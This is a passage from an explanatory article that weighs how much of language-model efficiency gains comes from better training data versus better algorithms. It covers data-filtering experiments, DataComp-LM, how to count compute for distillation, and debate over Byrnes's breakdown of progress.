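The compute savings are less independent than the scores. If they multiplied, the newest recipe and dataset together would cut compute 44-fold, about three times the measured figure. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined several changes to the model. Because of the shortfall, the split again depends on which changes first. Assuming that both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, data gets 92% of the joint gain if it changes first and 52% if it changes second. The average over the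 two orders, known as the Shapley value, is 72%.

Suppose that better data accounted for 72% of efficiency gains in language models generally. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute, better data for about 29%, and algorithms in the narrow sense for about 11%. This calculation combines a ratio from tiny models with a rate from other models and tests, so it only illustrates how much of the progress credited to "algorithms" could be due to data.

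### Why larger models may differ

GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest models in the experiment, and Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less at that scale. A small model can learn only a little, so every poor page takes the place of a better one, while a large model can learn from almost everything. Strict filtering could even hurt a large model, because the developer would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times.

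Better recipes probably matter more at large scale. Much research on models has gone into keeping long training runs stable and fitting them into memory. This work saves little compute in a run of 10^19 FLOP, but a run of 10^25 FLOP may fail without it. The experiment also leaves out improvements in tokenisers and methods that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. Patel and Han did only limited tuning of the training settings, and they consider the gain from recipes more uncertain than their error bars indicate.

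However, they also left out some of the data improvements that Millidge emphasises, including synthetic text and material from paid experts. Most of their datasets are selections from the same web crawl. The experiment is good evidence that filtering helped small models more than new recipes did, but it can't show how much each contributed to frontier models.

### Why another estimate is only threefold

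Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data contributed at most a threefold gain. They based this on *DataComp-LM*, a controlled comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), and ran no experiments on datasets themselves.

Li and colleagues kept the model and training recipe fixed and changed only the training text. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens and averaged their results on 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers 100. Models trained on four well-known older datasets scored between 34.2 and 36.9, while the model trained on the team's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 44.1.

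The threefold figure describes the range among most of the older datasets. Gundlach and colleagues also cite the same study's tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline, which is close to Patel and Han's 12-fold gain for an even newer dataset. The estimates of 3 and 12 therefore differ mainly because the teams compared different datasets. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably left out the newest ones, because their reconstruction ends in 2023.

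Scale explains little of the difference. Training each of those 7-billion-parameter models took 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, 570 times Patel and Han's largest budget, and better data still helped a lot. Li and colleagues also found that datasets ranked nearly the same on small models as on larger ones, although the amount of compute that better data saves could still change with scale.

One of their better-known results is harder to interpret. A model trained mostly on DCLM-Baseline roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than makes the best use of training compute, so some of the saving comes from training on fewer tokens rather than on better text.

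How much a dataset appears to help also depends on the benchmark. The best filter that Li and colleagues tested keeps the 10% of pages most similar to answers to instructions and to popular explanations on Reddit. Such text probably suits question-answering tests, and the resulting models did less well on code and mathematics. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on the Pile gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. The Pile includes medical papers, computer code and court opinions, which probably help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. It could give better results than OpenWebText on a test of law or programming.

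This makes it risky to use the 12-fold gain to explain the progress Ho and colleagues measured, which was in perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Fogelson, a co-author of the Gundlach study, also says the team doesn't claim that data must account for the gap between its reconstruction and the 22,000-fold estimate.

### Compute spent on a teacher model

Distillation complicates the split further. For distilled models such as Nvidia's Minitron, most studies count only the compute used to train the small "student" model, not the larger "teacher" it learns from, so the benefit of the teacher's compute looks like a gain in efficiency.

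Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out what a full count would include. With the usual approximations, it is:

compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher. D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher learned from. The first term covers training the student, the second covers the teacher's predictions for the student's text, and the third covers training the teacher.

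Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants a model with 5 billion parameters. Ordinary training on 1 trillion tokens would take 30 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer instead trains the model on 100 billion tokens to imitate a teacher model with 50 billion parameters, which was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and gets the same performance. The three terms are then 3 × 10^21 FLOP for training the smaller model, 10 × 10^21 for running the teacher on the 100 billion tokens, and 300 × 10^21 for training the teacher.

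Suppose also that the developer's previous model took 3 × 10^21 FLOP of ordinary training. Effective compute has grown tenfold since then, but compute's share of that growth depends on what the developer counts.

| Compute counted | Total (10^21 FLOP) | Efficiency compared with ordinary training | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 3 | 10 times better | 0% |
| Also the teacher's predictions | 13 | 2.3 times better | 64% |
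| Also one-thirtieth of the teacher's training | 23 | 1.3 times better | 88% |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 313 | 10 times worse | Over 100% |

The third row applies if 30 students share the compute used to train the teacher. In this example, 18 students would save as much compute as training the teacher used.

Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation using student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. By the scaling law they fitted, a student never does better than a conventionally trained model of the same size with the same total compute, if the student's total includes training the teacher. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a limit that rises with the student's size.

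The first row is the right one for a company that wants a cheap copy of an existing model, but it is hard to defend as an account of where past progress came from, because the student couldn't exist without the teacher. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward one student is also unfair if the company sells access to the teacher. Ho adds that the usual meaning of effective compute doesn't apply to distillation. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP can't use it to get the capabilities of a much larger model.

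This problem affects estimates of catch-up progress most, such as the 16- to 60-fold yearly gains in MIRI's analysis.

### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Similar rates can also describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares three of them. Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency now improves about fourfold a year. Another study led by Hans Gundlach found a yearly gain of about threefold, but in the cost of running models rather than training them.

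Byrnes sorts the underlying changes into five groups:

- Improvements to the core learning method, which he puts at less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction.
- Methods that let models read longer passages, which he considers important but can't quantify.
- Engineering for particular chips and training set-ups, which can't keep compounding because no chip can exceed full use.
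- Better data, including distillation.
- Changes that don't translate easily into efficiency, such as training on human feedback and the ability to handle images.

He attributes most of the eight-month rate to scaling up the transformer, and most of the fall in running costs to distillation. He suspects that Amodei's figure double-counts some engineering. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed that it uses) drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. If engineers restore utilisation to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider sees more compute at the same utilisation as before, so the outsider's figure for compute growth already includes that gain, and adding the company's figure would count it twice.

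As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on the same 22 tasks Li and colleagues used. It costs about $73 to train, 600 times less than GPT-2 did seven years earlier. He suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, engineering 2.5-fold and data 8-fold. On a log scale, data accounts for 45% of the reduction not due to hardware. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show that a large role for data is plausible but don't measure it.

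### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers objected that Amodei had described the current rate, not the average since 2019. Byrnes changed his wording but still doubts that progress used to be much slower, since the easiest improvements should have come first. Another reader listed many methods, used in recent Chinese models, that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested in their small-scale experiments. Partly in response, Byrnes raised his estimate for learning methods from 3–5× to 10×.

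The same reader pointed to Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model. On a common-sense test, Gopher matched the score of two groups of open models from 2023 while using about a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as a large gain made without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the result. Nobody can settle this from the published models because both the methods and the data differed.

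Another commenter defended the eight-month estimate, arguing that Ho and colleagues had many models from different years and with different amounts of compute, so their formula should show no progress if later models did no better with the same compute. That is a fair point in principle, although the commenter conceded that compute and time were too closely correlated for a precise answer.

Byrnes also argues that better data hardly explains the eight-month rate, because better data does little to lower perplexity on a fixed text. Ho and colleagues, however, write that the compute savings they measured reflect both better algorithms and better data, and they leave the size of each contribution to future research.

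The most basic objection was that the boundary between data and algorithms is unclear. Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers, but those problems were of little use for training until researchers had developed the method. Systems that learn by playing against themselves produce their own data. In such cases neither the data nor the algorithm would have led to much progress alone, so dividing the credit between them is again a matter of convention.

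### Whether gains from data can continue

The distinction still matters for forecasts, because improvements in data may run out sooner than improvements in algorithms. Developers can improve a fixed collection of web pages only so much by filtering it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large part of the measured efficiency gains. It argues that these improvements have so far mostly brought training data closer to the level of human experts. To go beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples than any people have produced.

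Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown, not a halt in progress, because developers can already build problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. It also notes that training data in many fields is already close to expert level. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.
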